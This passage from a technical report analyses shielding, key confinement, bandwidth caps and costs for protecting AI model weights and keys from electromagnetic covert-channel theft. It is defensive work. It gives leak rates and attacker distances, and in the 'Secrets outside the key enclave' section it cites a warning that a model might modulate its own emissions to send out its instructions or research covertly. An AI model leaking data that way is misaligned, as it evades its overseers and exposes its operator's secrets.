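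Steel does little against slow magnetic fields. Lining a 4 by 4 m enclave with 1 mm of magnetic alloy instead takes about 0.6 metric tons of alloy, compared with 64 for the whole hall. The enclave could also disconnect from the grid and run on batteries whenever it uses the master key. An hour on batteries takes 28 kWh, compared with 78 MWh for the whole cluster. Inspectors could also open every server in the enclave, which takes 160 hours at 20 servers per rack, compared with more than 18,000 hours for the cluster's compute trays.

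### Three boundaries on the reference cluster

The table compares three places to put the shield. It assumes a 4 by 4 m room for the key enclave and uses the earlier dimensions for pods and the hall. It has two rows for the weight racks because the number of racks that hold weights depends on the job.

| Boundary | Racks to shield | Shield area | Secrets still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-management enclave | 4 | 70 m² | Working keys and decrypted weights in the accelerators; research secrets |
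| Weight racks, one pod serving a model | 8 | 100 m² | Master keys, unless they have their own enclave; research secrets on other machines |
| Weight racks, whole cluster training a model | 512 | 6,500 m² | Master keys, unless they have their own enclave; research secrets on support racks and in offices |
| Whole hall | 1,026 | 7,300 m² | Anything a receiver inside the hall can pick up; research secrets in offices |

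At an assumed 288 GB of memory per accelerator, one rack could hold about 20 copies of a terabyte model, so a single pod could serve the model to a modest number of users. Training on the full cluster puts weights in every accelerator rack, so all 64 pods would need shielding, which takes almost as much metal as shielding the hall. Shielding individual pods therefore suits an operator who loads its most sensitive model only on one or two reserved pods.

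Shielding a whole hall covers the most equipment but is too weak to protect long-lived keys. Even with 100 dB of shielding, a receiver in a van 50 m away could pick up a key in 11 hours. An operator who shields the hall still needs a more heavily shielded enclave inside it for these keys.

Concentrating protection on key stores or weight servers also makes sense only if the operator is the defender. In the treaty inspections MIRI has in mind, the data center's owner may be the attacker and already holds the keys, so the inspectors have to limit leakage from every pod instead.

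### Secrets outside the key enclave

The main objection to protecting only key stores or weight servers is that accelerators cannot compute with encrypted weights. During a training run, 36,864 chips outside the enclave hold working keys and decrypted weights. If malware infects the code running on those chips, it can read the weights and send them out through any channel it can control.

The size of the weights protects them less than it seems to. RAND notes that a thief could copy only 4 bits of each weight and still get a model that performs well. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each word, and a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file. Treating a terabyte of weights as 100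 GB cuts the time needed to leak them by a factor of ten. At BitJabber's 300 kb/s, the theft takes one month instead of ten. At the theoretical maximum rate for 512 unshielded racks and a receiver 1 km away, it takes less than three hours instead of 27.

Research secrets are smaller still. At 1 kb/s, a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method leaks in 80 seconds, and a megabyte of code in a little over two hours. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, is entirely about protecting such knowledge. Encryption protects research secrets less well than it protects weights, because researchers have to read and edit them on ordinary computers.

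A covert channel is rarely the easiest way to steal an idea. RAND notes that a model's architecture (the structure that the weights fill in) is small enough for an engineer to memorize and that many employees need to know it. An operator that has not yet vetted its staff or banned personal devices would gain little from shielding its offices.

The AI model itself could also be the sender. Thiergart and colleagues warn that advanced models might modulate electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. Encryption outside the chip doesn't prevent this, because the model runs inside the chip. But a model normally has no way to read its own weights, so it could more easily leak its instructions or the research it is working on than its weights.

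### Replacing keys often

If a key expires sooner, the attacker has less time to receive it. In the earlier 1 GHz example, a key that lasts a year needs about 163 dB of shielding and added noise, compared with 137 dB for a key that lasts a day, 123 dB for an hour and 105 dB for a minute. The best single enclosure provides close to 105 dB.

Replacing keys works well for those that grant access to a system or protect traffic between accelerators, as long as nobody has recorded the traffic. It works badly for stored weights, because an attacker who has an encrypted copy can decrypt it with the old key at any time, and malware can keep sending that key long after the operator has replaced it. The operator therefore also has to keep encrypted copies from leaving.

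Training produces many such copies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint, which saves the state of a training run so it can resume after a failure, is also a portable copy of the model. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between protected sites to travel on encrypted physical media, which a thief could intercept and pair with a leaked key. Each shipment should have its own key, which the sender should deliver separately after the media arrive.

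Current accelerators can already use short-lived keys, since replacing keys is mostly a software task. Re-encrypting a terabyte at 10 GB per second takes less than two minutes.

### Confining keys to chips

If keys never leave the accelerator in readable form, malware cannot read them and so cannot encode them. An attacker then has to infer the keys from the chip's own emanations while the chip encrypts and decrypts. Such attacks usually combine many measurements of the same key, so frequent key changes also help here.

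For the second-highest of its five security levels, RAND calls for the key that encrypts the weights to be generated and stored only inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that other software cannot read. That environment would run only approved, signed code, which could output the model's answers but not its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list hardware isolation and attestation of the running software among the guarantees needed for confidential inference (running a model without exposing it or its users' data).

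Current accelerators only partly support this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation in the reference cluster, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They want the accelerator to enforce both by itself, so that a compromised server cannot interfere.

The security guarantees of commercial designs also exclude physical attacks, which may well include measuring a chip's power draw or radio emissions. IAPS considers today's AI hardware likely to be poorly defended against such measurements and notes that independent researchers have trouble checking because the designs are proprietary.

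Even with signed code, a compromised server might call approved operations in an unapproved order to extract data that no single operation would reveal. Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks the order of tasks. Operators could also combine many operations into a few large routines and verify each routine. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to develop.

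### Limiting outgoing bandwidth

A limit on outgoing data protects weights even if nobody notices the theft. At the same security level, RAND suggests capping the data leaving the protected system each year at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. Hardware such as limited-bandwidth cables would enforce the cap. For a terabyte of weights, the cap averages about 13 kb/s, or 1.3 kb/s with the smaller effective size of 100 GB.

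These are tight limits for a large cluster. At two bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 13 kb/s carries about 800 tokens a second, or one per second for every 46 accelerators. A public chat service could not operate at that rate, but a company that uses its model mainly for internal research might. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out only high-level plans for experiments. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

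Bandwidth caps need no special accelerator features, so an operator can introduce them with current hardware. But capping the network achieves little if the racks can leak data much faster by radio. Under the earlier link budget, holding all 512 racks to a combined 1.3 kb/s takes 48 dB of shielding if the receiver is 1 km away, or 74 dB if it is in a van 50 m away. An 80 dB hall shield is enough in both cases.

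No practical bandwidth cap protects a key, because even a 1.3 kb/s channel carries a 256-bit key in a fifth of a second. Instead, a simple device at the enclave's wall could restrict the link between the key enclave and the accelerators to messages of a fixed length and format, addressed to known accelerators. Malware inside the enclave might still hide some data in those messages.

Weights and keys therefore need different amounts of shielding. If working keys stay on the chips and there is a cap on the network, a hall shield of 50 to 80 dB is reasonable for the weights, while the master keys need about 140 dB around a few racks. If the chips cannot keep their working keys secret, the stronger shield must also cover the accelerators, which removes most of the advantage of protecting only a few racks.

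### What the SL5 Standard asks for

Thiergart and colleagues combine a protected core with broad shielding around it. Their SL5 Network covers the development, training and internal use of protected models and has no outside connections. All its hardware, including computers in remote offices, must be in "Red Zones" with radio shielding, conditioned power and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Within the network, "Weight Enclaves" contain the systems that work directly with protected weights. Any system that processes those weights must also sit in a shielded rack that meets NSA 94-106, the 100 dB specification.

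In the reference cluster, a Weight Enclave would be large, because a full training run would put all 512 accelerator racks inside it. The operator would have to shield both the hall and every rack, using about 13,900 m² of metal.

The draft is less exact about shielding. It summarizes NSA 94-106 as requiring 100 dB of shielding from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, but that specification requires only 20 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz. The draft gives no decibel figure for the Red Zones and refers instead to TEMPEST/1-92, a US document whose title describes laboratory tests for compromising emanations.

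In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, and whether a Weight Enclave should be a separate rack, room or building. They also have not settled which TEMPEST zone applies or how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. The calculations above support a reduced specification for accelerator racks if the chips can confine their keys, and the full one for racks that store master keys.

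### RAND, NIST, IAPS and the Foundation for American Innovation

RAND's 2024 report sets out protection against emanations in two increasing steps. The second-highest level covers only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". At this level, devices that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through windows or stand near a thin wall beside an untrusted space. RAND says this level doesn't require the protection of a secure government facility, so the operator would not need a shielded room.

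RAND's highest security level requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence material. RAND also wants the equipment on external connections to add noise and time delays. It specifies no shielding effectiveness and says that nobody can currently reach this level. One of its two storage options keeps the weights themselves, not just the keys, inside a new kind of HSM that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. Every accelerator would then in effect be its own enclave, but RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

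RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run finished models. It is more optimistic about this narrower task and says builders could start today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. In return, the operator accepts fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. In the reference cluster, this would suit one or two reserved pods better than a training run. Such a facility would still need the physical countermeasures, because a data diode controls the light in a fiber but does not weaken a radio signal or hide a change in power draw.

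The draft from NIST, the US standards institute, does not discuss emanations or shielding. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, not the building or site, but they support parts of the concentrated design, including protected hardware for keys, confidential computing and rate limits on the gateways of high-security data centers. They mention side channels mainly as a risk between customers who share hardware and as a way to steal credentials from a server's management controller.

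IAPS is more direct, listing electromagnetic and power measurements that reveal encryption keys among the attacks that defenders neglect, and naming covert channels as one way to steal weights. It wants governments to fund research on hardening AI chips against side channels. That research would address the weakest part of the case for concentrating protection on key stores or weight servers.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy institute, found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. In the near term, it recommends adapting existing standards, starting with NIST's general catalog of security controls. The catalog's control for emanations, which Thiergart and colleagues also use, requires organizations to follow national policy based on how their information is classified. A private company whose weights are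 not classified therefore has to choose its own level of protection.

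## What the countermeasures cost for tens of thousands of accelerators

A company choosing its level of protection needs to know what each level costs, but the papers on attacks offer little help. Guri calls shielding "costly and not applied on a broad scale" in *RAMBO* and "costly and impractical as a large-scale solution" in *COVID-bit*, but gives no price in either paper. Guri repeats the claim in *AIR-FI*, citing the web page of a company that sells jammers.

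Companies have bought shielding on a large scale. In Compliance Magazine reports that several Fortune 1,000 companies have had pulse-protected facilities built, and that one wanted more than 100,000 square feet (9,300 m²) protected, about three times the floor area of the reference cluster's hall. Whether shielding is too expensive depends on the value of what it protects, and the cluster's 512 accelerator racks cost about $2 billion at an assumed $4 million each.

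### A shielded command building in 1980

The most useful cost breakdown is IIT Research Institute's estimate for a welded steel shield for a military command building 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high (18 by 61 by 6 m). It uses Chicago wages and material prices from December 1979. Without the shield, the building would have cost about $475,000.

The last column of the table converts the construction cost to 2026 dollars per square foot of shield. The conversion uses the building's outer surface of 34,400 square feet and an assumed 4.5-fold rise in building costs, slightly more than the rise in US consumer prices.

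| Design | Construction | With 20 years of testing and upkeep | Construction per square foot, 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| New building, welded steel outside | $875,000 | $1.06 million | $115 |
| New building, welded steel inside | $910,000 | $1.10 million | $120 |
| Retrofit, interior walls replaced | $1.46–1.52 million | $1.64–1.70 million | $190–200 |
| Retrofit, interior walls kept | $1.75–1.84 million | $1.94–2.03 million | $230–240 |
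| New building, sheets fastened with pins | $340,000 | $0.53 million | $45 |

Retrofitting a shield costs about 50% more than installing one in a new building if workers replace the interior walls. If the walls stay, crews have to shield both faces of each one, and the retrofit costs nearly twice as much as a shield in a new building.

Most of the cost is labor. In the second design, ironworkers account for 74% of the direct cost and shielding materials for 21%. A weaker welded shield would have saved nothing, because the thinnest sheet that crews could weld on site was already thick enough for 100 dB. The pinned design avoids most of the welding and costs about half as much over its life, but IIT Research Institute had no test results for a whole building of this kind. It also doubted that the floor would last, and a welded floor would add about $100,000. The US Army's construction laboratory,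 USACERL, later built and tested a structure made of thin galvanized steel and ordinary nails.

Testing and upkeep cost $186,000 in every design. About $33,000 of this pays for inspection during construction, $11,000 for acceptance tests, and $142,500 for 20 years of maintenance, including $64,500 for replacement doors. Repairing seams that fail the tests would cost extra.

The estimate leaves out architects' and engineers' fees and the filters, surge arresters and circuit breakers at the power and signal entries. IIT Research Institute planned tests only up to 100 MHz. Welded sheet would block higher frequencies too, but better doors, vents and tests for those frequencies would raise the price.

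### The same shield around the reference cluster

The hall shield has an area of about 79,000 square feet. At $120 per square foot, it would cost $9.4 million, or about 0.5% of the price of the racks.

Wages provide a check on that figure. The second design needed almost exactly one hour of work per square foot. At an assumed $100 an hour, with materials, overhead and profit scaled from the original estimate, the price is about $155 per square foot, or $12 million for the hall. RSMeans' *The Cost of Building Data Centers in 2026* (2026) puts data center construction at $613 per square foot of floor in Chicago and $505 on average across the US, so the same work at a typical US site might cost nearly a fifth less than these Chicago-based estimates.

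A separate estimate, based on guidance from the US Army Corps of Engineers, is of the same order of magnitude. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) covers the rooms in which the US government handles intelligence material. It adds 100% of an office's base cost for a SCIF that needs TEMPEST shielding and 30% for one that needs only soundproofing. Its sample base cost is $252 per square foot of floor, so the difference, which is the cost of the shielding, is about $177 per square foot. If building costs have risen by half since 2012, the shielding would now cost $265 per square foot, or $8.6 million for the hall.

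The percentage the shield adds to the building's cost depends on whether the building is priced by floor area or by power capacity. At RSMeans' US average, an ordinary data center with the same floor area would cost $16 million, and the shield would add 58 to 74%. But the reference hall has to power and cool 85 MW of equipment. At an assumed $10 million per megawatt, the hall would cost $850 million, and the shield would add little more than 1%.

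The cost of a shield depends mainly on its surface area, while the cost of an AI building depends mainly on its power, so percentages quoted for other buildings are a poor guide. BEST EMP Solutions' *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, a vendor's summary of two talks, says protection against electromagnetic attack adds 3 to 10% to the cost of a new facility and 10% to more than 30% in a retrofit. For the new hall, that could mean anywhere from $0.5 million to $85 million.

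The retrofit figures are even harder to apply to an AI hall. They include the cost of replacing the heating, wiring and plumbing of a small command building, and an AI hall has far more equipment to remove and reinstall. At $190 to $240 per square foot, a retrofitted hall shield would cost $15 million to $19 million, but emptying the hall could easily cost more.

### MIRI's estimate for one pod

MIRI estimates that the parts for its pod defenses would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of eight racks. For all 64 pods, that is $2.2 million to $9.6 million. The raw steel sheet for one enclosure would cost only $310 to $445, though MIRI expects fabrication to cost much more. It says power filters would likely be the main expense, perhaps followed by the jamming and monitoring electronics.

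The estimate depends on mass production for AI clusters worldwide. Manufacturers now make most such filters to order, largely by hand, and MIRI had trouble finding out what they would cost in volume. For its low-end estimate, it doubled the total price of a filter's main components to cover assembly and testing. If each of a pod's 64 power cables needed four filters, even the $150,000 estimate would leave less than $600 per filter and nothing for the rest of the design. Bringing in one large feed and dividing it inside the pod would require only about 40 filters, which makes the estimate more plausible.

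The figure comes from MIRI's three-week survey and is for a design that gives limited protection. The design allows leaks of a few kilobits per second and relies partly on deterring a facility owner who cannot risk being caught. A foreign spy service attacking a company has much less to fear from discovery.

Guards and inspections are extra and can cost more than the equipment. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, more than four times MIRI's high estimate for equipping the whole cluster.

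Optical conversion would also exceed the estimate's upper bound of 0.5%. MIRI expects it to cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price in a training cluster. Converting every fiber link between pods in the reference cluster would take 147,000 transceivers, which would cost $74 million at an assumed $500 each. An operator worried only about malware on stock hardware can probably skip this expense.

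### Secure rooms, filters and searches

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a recent average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot of floor for secure rooms, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* says construction often costs more than $500. At those prices, a 4 by 4 m room would cost $60,000 to $172,000, and a room the size of the hall would cost $11 million to $32 million.

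A SCIF at these prices may provide much less shielding than the 100 dB class. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a contractor's guide to the new US rules, gives a target of at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. The price also covers soundproofing and other security features that don't block radio signals. But small rooms generally cost more per square foot, according to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*, so a very small enclave could exceed the range.

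Ramsey Electronics' *The Ultimate Guide to SCIF Interfaces* prices the filtered connections into such rooms at $2,000 to more than $10,000. Public prices for large power filters, shielded racks and monitoring systems are harder to find. The calculations below assume:

- **Power filters:** $1,000 to $5,000 for each 200-ampere filter.
- **Shielded racks:** $40,000 for a cabinet that holds ordinary servers.
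- **Jamming and monitoring:** $20,000 to $100,000 of electronics per pod.
- **Labor:** $75 an hour for guards and technicians, and $150 for search specialists.
- **Electricity:** $80 per megawatt-hour, or about $0.7 million for each megawatt used continuously for a year.

At these rates, one full sweep of the cluster for hidden devices costs about $200,000, and quarterly sweeps cost $800,000 a year. Staffing a permanent monitoring system costs about $260,000 a year. The sensors would be extra, but even at $10,000 per rack they would cost only $5 million.

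Supervising the builders can cost as much as the shield. For a medium-sized shielded room in the US with a low or medium technical threat, USACE adds 100% of the base office cost for this construction security, or about $12 million for the reference hall at 2026 prices. In USACE's example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF without shielding, construction security costs $1.7 million and the extra construction costs $1.5 million. A company that fears planted transmitters needs some of this supervision, because a builder could hide a device behind the shield before the hall holds any secrets.

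### Delay, idle racks and energy

If the racks lose their value evenly over five years, the cluster loses $1.1 million a day and each pod about $17,500. Leaving the racks idle for a month costs $34 million, nearly three times the higher estimate for the steel shield around the hall.

Such delays are plausible. Bryan Construction warns that soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. Area Development says defense contractors generally have four to five years to meet the new SCIF rules, so AI companies will be competing with them for the same parts and workers. At one hour of work per square foot, shielding the hall takes 79,000 hours, or about nine months for fifty workers on 40-hour weeks. DAVIS Construction advises owners to leave time for repairs in case the shield fails its tests.

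Good planning can avoid much of this cost. If the operator schedules the racks to arrive after the acceptance test, it loses the use of the cluster for a time but does not pay for idle hardware. In an existing hall, a week spent installing a pod enclosure would cost about $120,000 in idle racks, nearly as much as MIRI's high estimate for the parts.

Slower repairs can cost much more over time. If technicians shut down all eight racks in each pod for one hour a week before entering, the cluster loses 0.6% of its capacity, worth $2.4 million a year. An hour every day would cost $17 million a year. A vestibule would avoid most of this loss, but a pod has little room for one.

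The extra electricity is comparatively cheap. Power filters at the limits of NAVFAC's template would waste 1.6 MW, which would cost $1.1 million a year. Running the small fans in GB300 trays at full speed would add about $0.6 million a year. A power floor at 90% of rated power, which raised energy use by 10.5% in one simulation, would cost $5.7 million a year.

The most expensive firmware measures reduce computing speed. Lowering the clock speed by 5% wastes the equivalent of about 1,800 accelerators, which cost $100 million. Using 1% of processing time for dummy work wastes $20 million of hardware. A shield around the whole hall could be cheaper than either of these measures, even though they need no new equipment.

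### Four packages

The next table covers new construction and five years of operation. The stripped-hardware package includes one custom order, light covers, delivery inspections and a checkpoint for personal devices. The pod package's low estimate is MIRI's, and its high estimate assumes welded steel, filters at $5,000 each and a weekly one-hour shutdown. The enclave is a 4 by 4 m room for four racks of key servers, and its high estimate includes four shielded cabinets and a lining of magnetic alloy. The hall's range depends mainly on the price of 2,400 power filters.

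| Package | Purchase and installation | Five years of operation | Total | Share of rack price | Assumption that moves the total most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped hardware and device bans | $0.3–3.5 million | $0.5–3.3 million | $0.8–7 million | 0.04–0.3% | Destroying all 299 sampled trays instead of five adds $65 million |
| Pod enclosures with filters and noise | $2.4–30 million | $5–21 million | $7–51 million | 0.4–2.5% | Shutting down for repairs daily instead of weekly adds $73 million |
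| 100 dB enclave | $0.1–0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.2–0.5 million | 0.01–0.03% | A separate guard day and night adds $3.3 million |
| 100 dB hall | $13–27 million | $1.5–7 million | $15–34 million | 0.7–1.6% | Each month that finished racks wait for the shield adds $34 million |

These totals are rough, and the prices of filters and electronics could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Doubling the high filter price would add about $13 million to the total for the pods and $12 million to the total for the hall. Neither increase would make shielding expensive compared with the racks.

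A shielded hall still needs the device ban and a separate enclave for long-lived keys. Together, the three measures would cost between $16 million and $41 million, or at most 2% of the rack price. Supervising the builders would add $12 million.

The choice between pods and a hall depends more on daily operations than on the amount of steel needed. Pods have slightly less shield area than the hall, but they need 128 doors, and upkeep of those doors alone costs about $0.4 million a year. Pods may still be competitive if technicians can do most repairs during planned breaks, but the hall is cheaper if each repair stops eight working racks.

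The percentages would be higher for a small cluster, because four key-server racks need much the same room whether they serve eight accelerator racks or 512. For a single pod, a $450,000 enclave would cost 1.4% as much as the pod's racks.

### What the US government got for its money

Protection can be a waste of money even when it is affordable. *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, cites an estimate that the Department of Defense was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on TEMPEST. The Air Force believed the protection added about 25% to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price.

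Much of this spending happened before anyone checked whether it was necessary. At four Air Force locations, officials required TEMPEST equipment for all classified data processing without evaluating the need. One contractor had planned to build two shielded enclosures but, after an evaluation, used cheaper measures instead and saved an estimated $800,000. In another case, an evaluation led to the use of measures costing about $90,000 in place of a shielded enclosure costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

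GAO also found that while the government was buying unnecessary protection in some places, it was failing to check for weaknesses in others. An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems showed that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspections.

The Joint Security Commission was more skeptical in 1994. Its chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* cites an intelligence review suggesting that agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a vulnerability that was very unlikely to be exploited. In one renovation, TEMPEST protection and complete separation of two secret US programs doubled the cost from $1.5 million to $3 million, just to keep the programs from detecting each other's emanations.

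The Commission argued that a foreign government was unlikely to risk such an operation inside the United States because an attacker would need expertise, a position near the target and considerable time to collect signals. It recommended using TEMPEST countermeasures at domestic sites only in response to specific evidence of a threat and with the approval of the agency or department head. Some agencies disagreed. They believed that the countermeasures discouraged attacks and that technical advances would make equipment more vulnerable.

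US policy has since moved toward the dissenters' view, at least for SCIFs. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the revised rules require radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, and many existing SCIFs, if not most, will need to be completely rebuilt. This shows that officials now think the risk justifies the expense, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

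### Whether AI weights change the calculation

Some researchers, including Thiergart and colleagues, think AI model weights should have stronger protection than the Commission considered necessary for ordinary classified work. One argument is that malware and infected phones remove some of the difficulties the Commission described, because the attacker no longer depends on accidental emanations or a spy near the target.

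TEMPEST protection could double the price of a government computer, while shielding the hall would add less than 2% to the price of the racks, even at the high estimate. Suppose a stolen model would cost its owner $2 billion, about as much as the racks. A $34 million hall shield pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft over five years by 1.7 percentage points. A $0.5 million enclave pays for itself if it lowers that chance by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000.

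But the loss counts only if the shield would have prevented the theft. An attacker who can put malware on an accelerator may be able to steal the weights through the network, and an insider may be able to carry them out on a drive. If those routes remain open, a shield could block every radio signal and barely change the risk of theft. The argument is stronger for shielding the enclave, which costs little and protects keys that can leak in seconds. The argument for shielding a hall depends on how well the operator has already secured everything else.

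The value of the weights makes an attack more attractive, but there are no well-documented cases outside the laboratory, so it is unclear whether attackers would choose a physical covert channel over the alternatives. GAO's advice to evaluate the need before buying countermeasures would be cheap to follow. Engineers could put one rack in a test chamber for a month, run software that tries to transmit, and measure the strength of the signal that escapes. A month of testing costs about $67,000 in lost value for a $4 million rack. With an assumed $200,000 for the laboratory, the whole test would cost less than 1% of the high estimate for a shielded hall. If the signal is 20 dB weaker than the link budget assumed, limiting all 512 racks to a combined 1 kb/s at a distance of 1 km would take 29 dB of shielding instead of 49.
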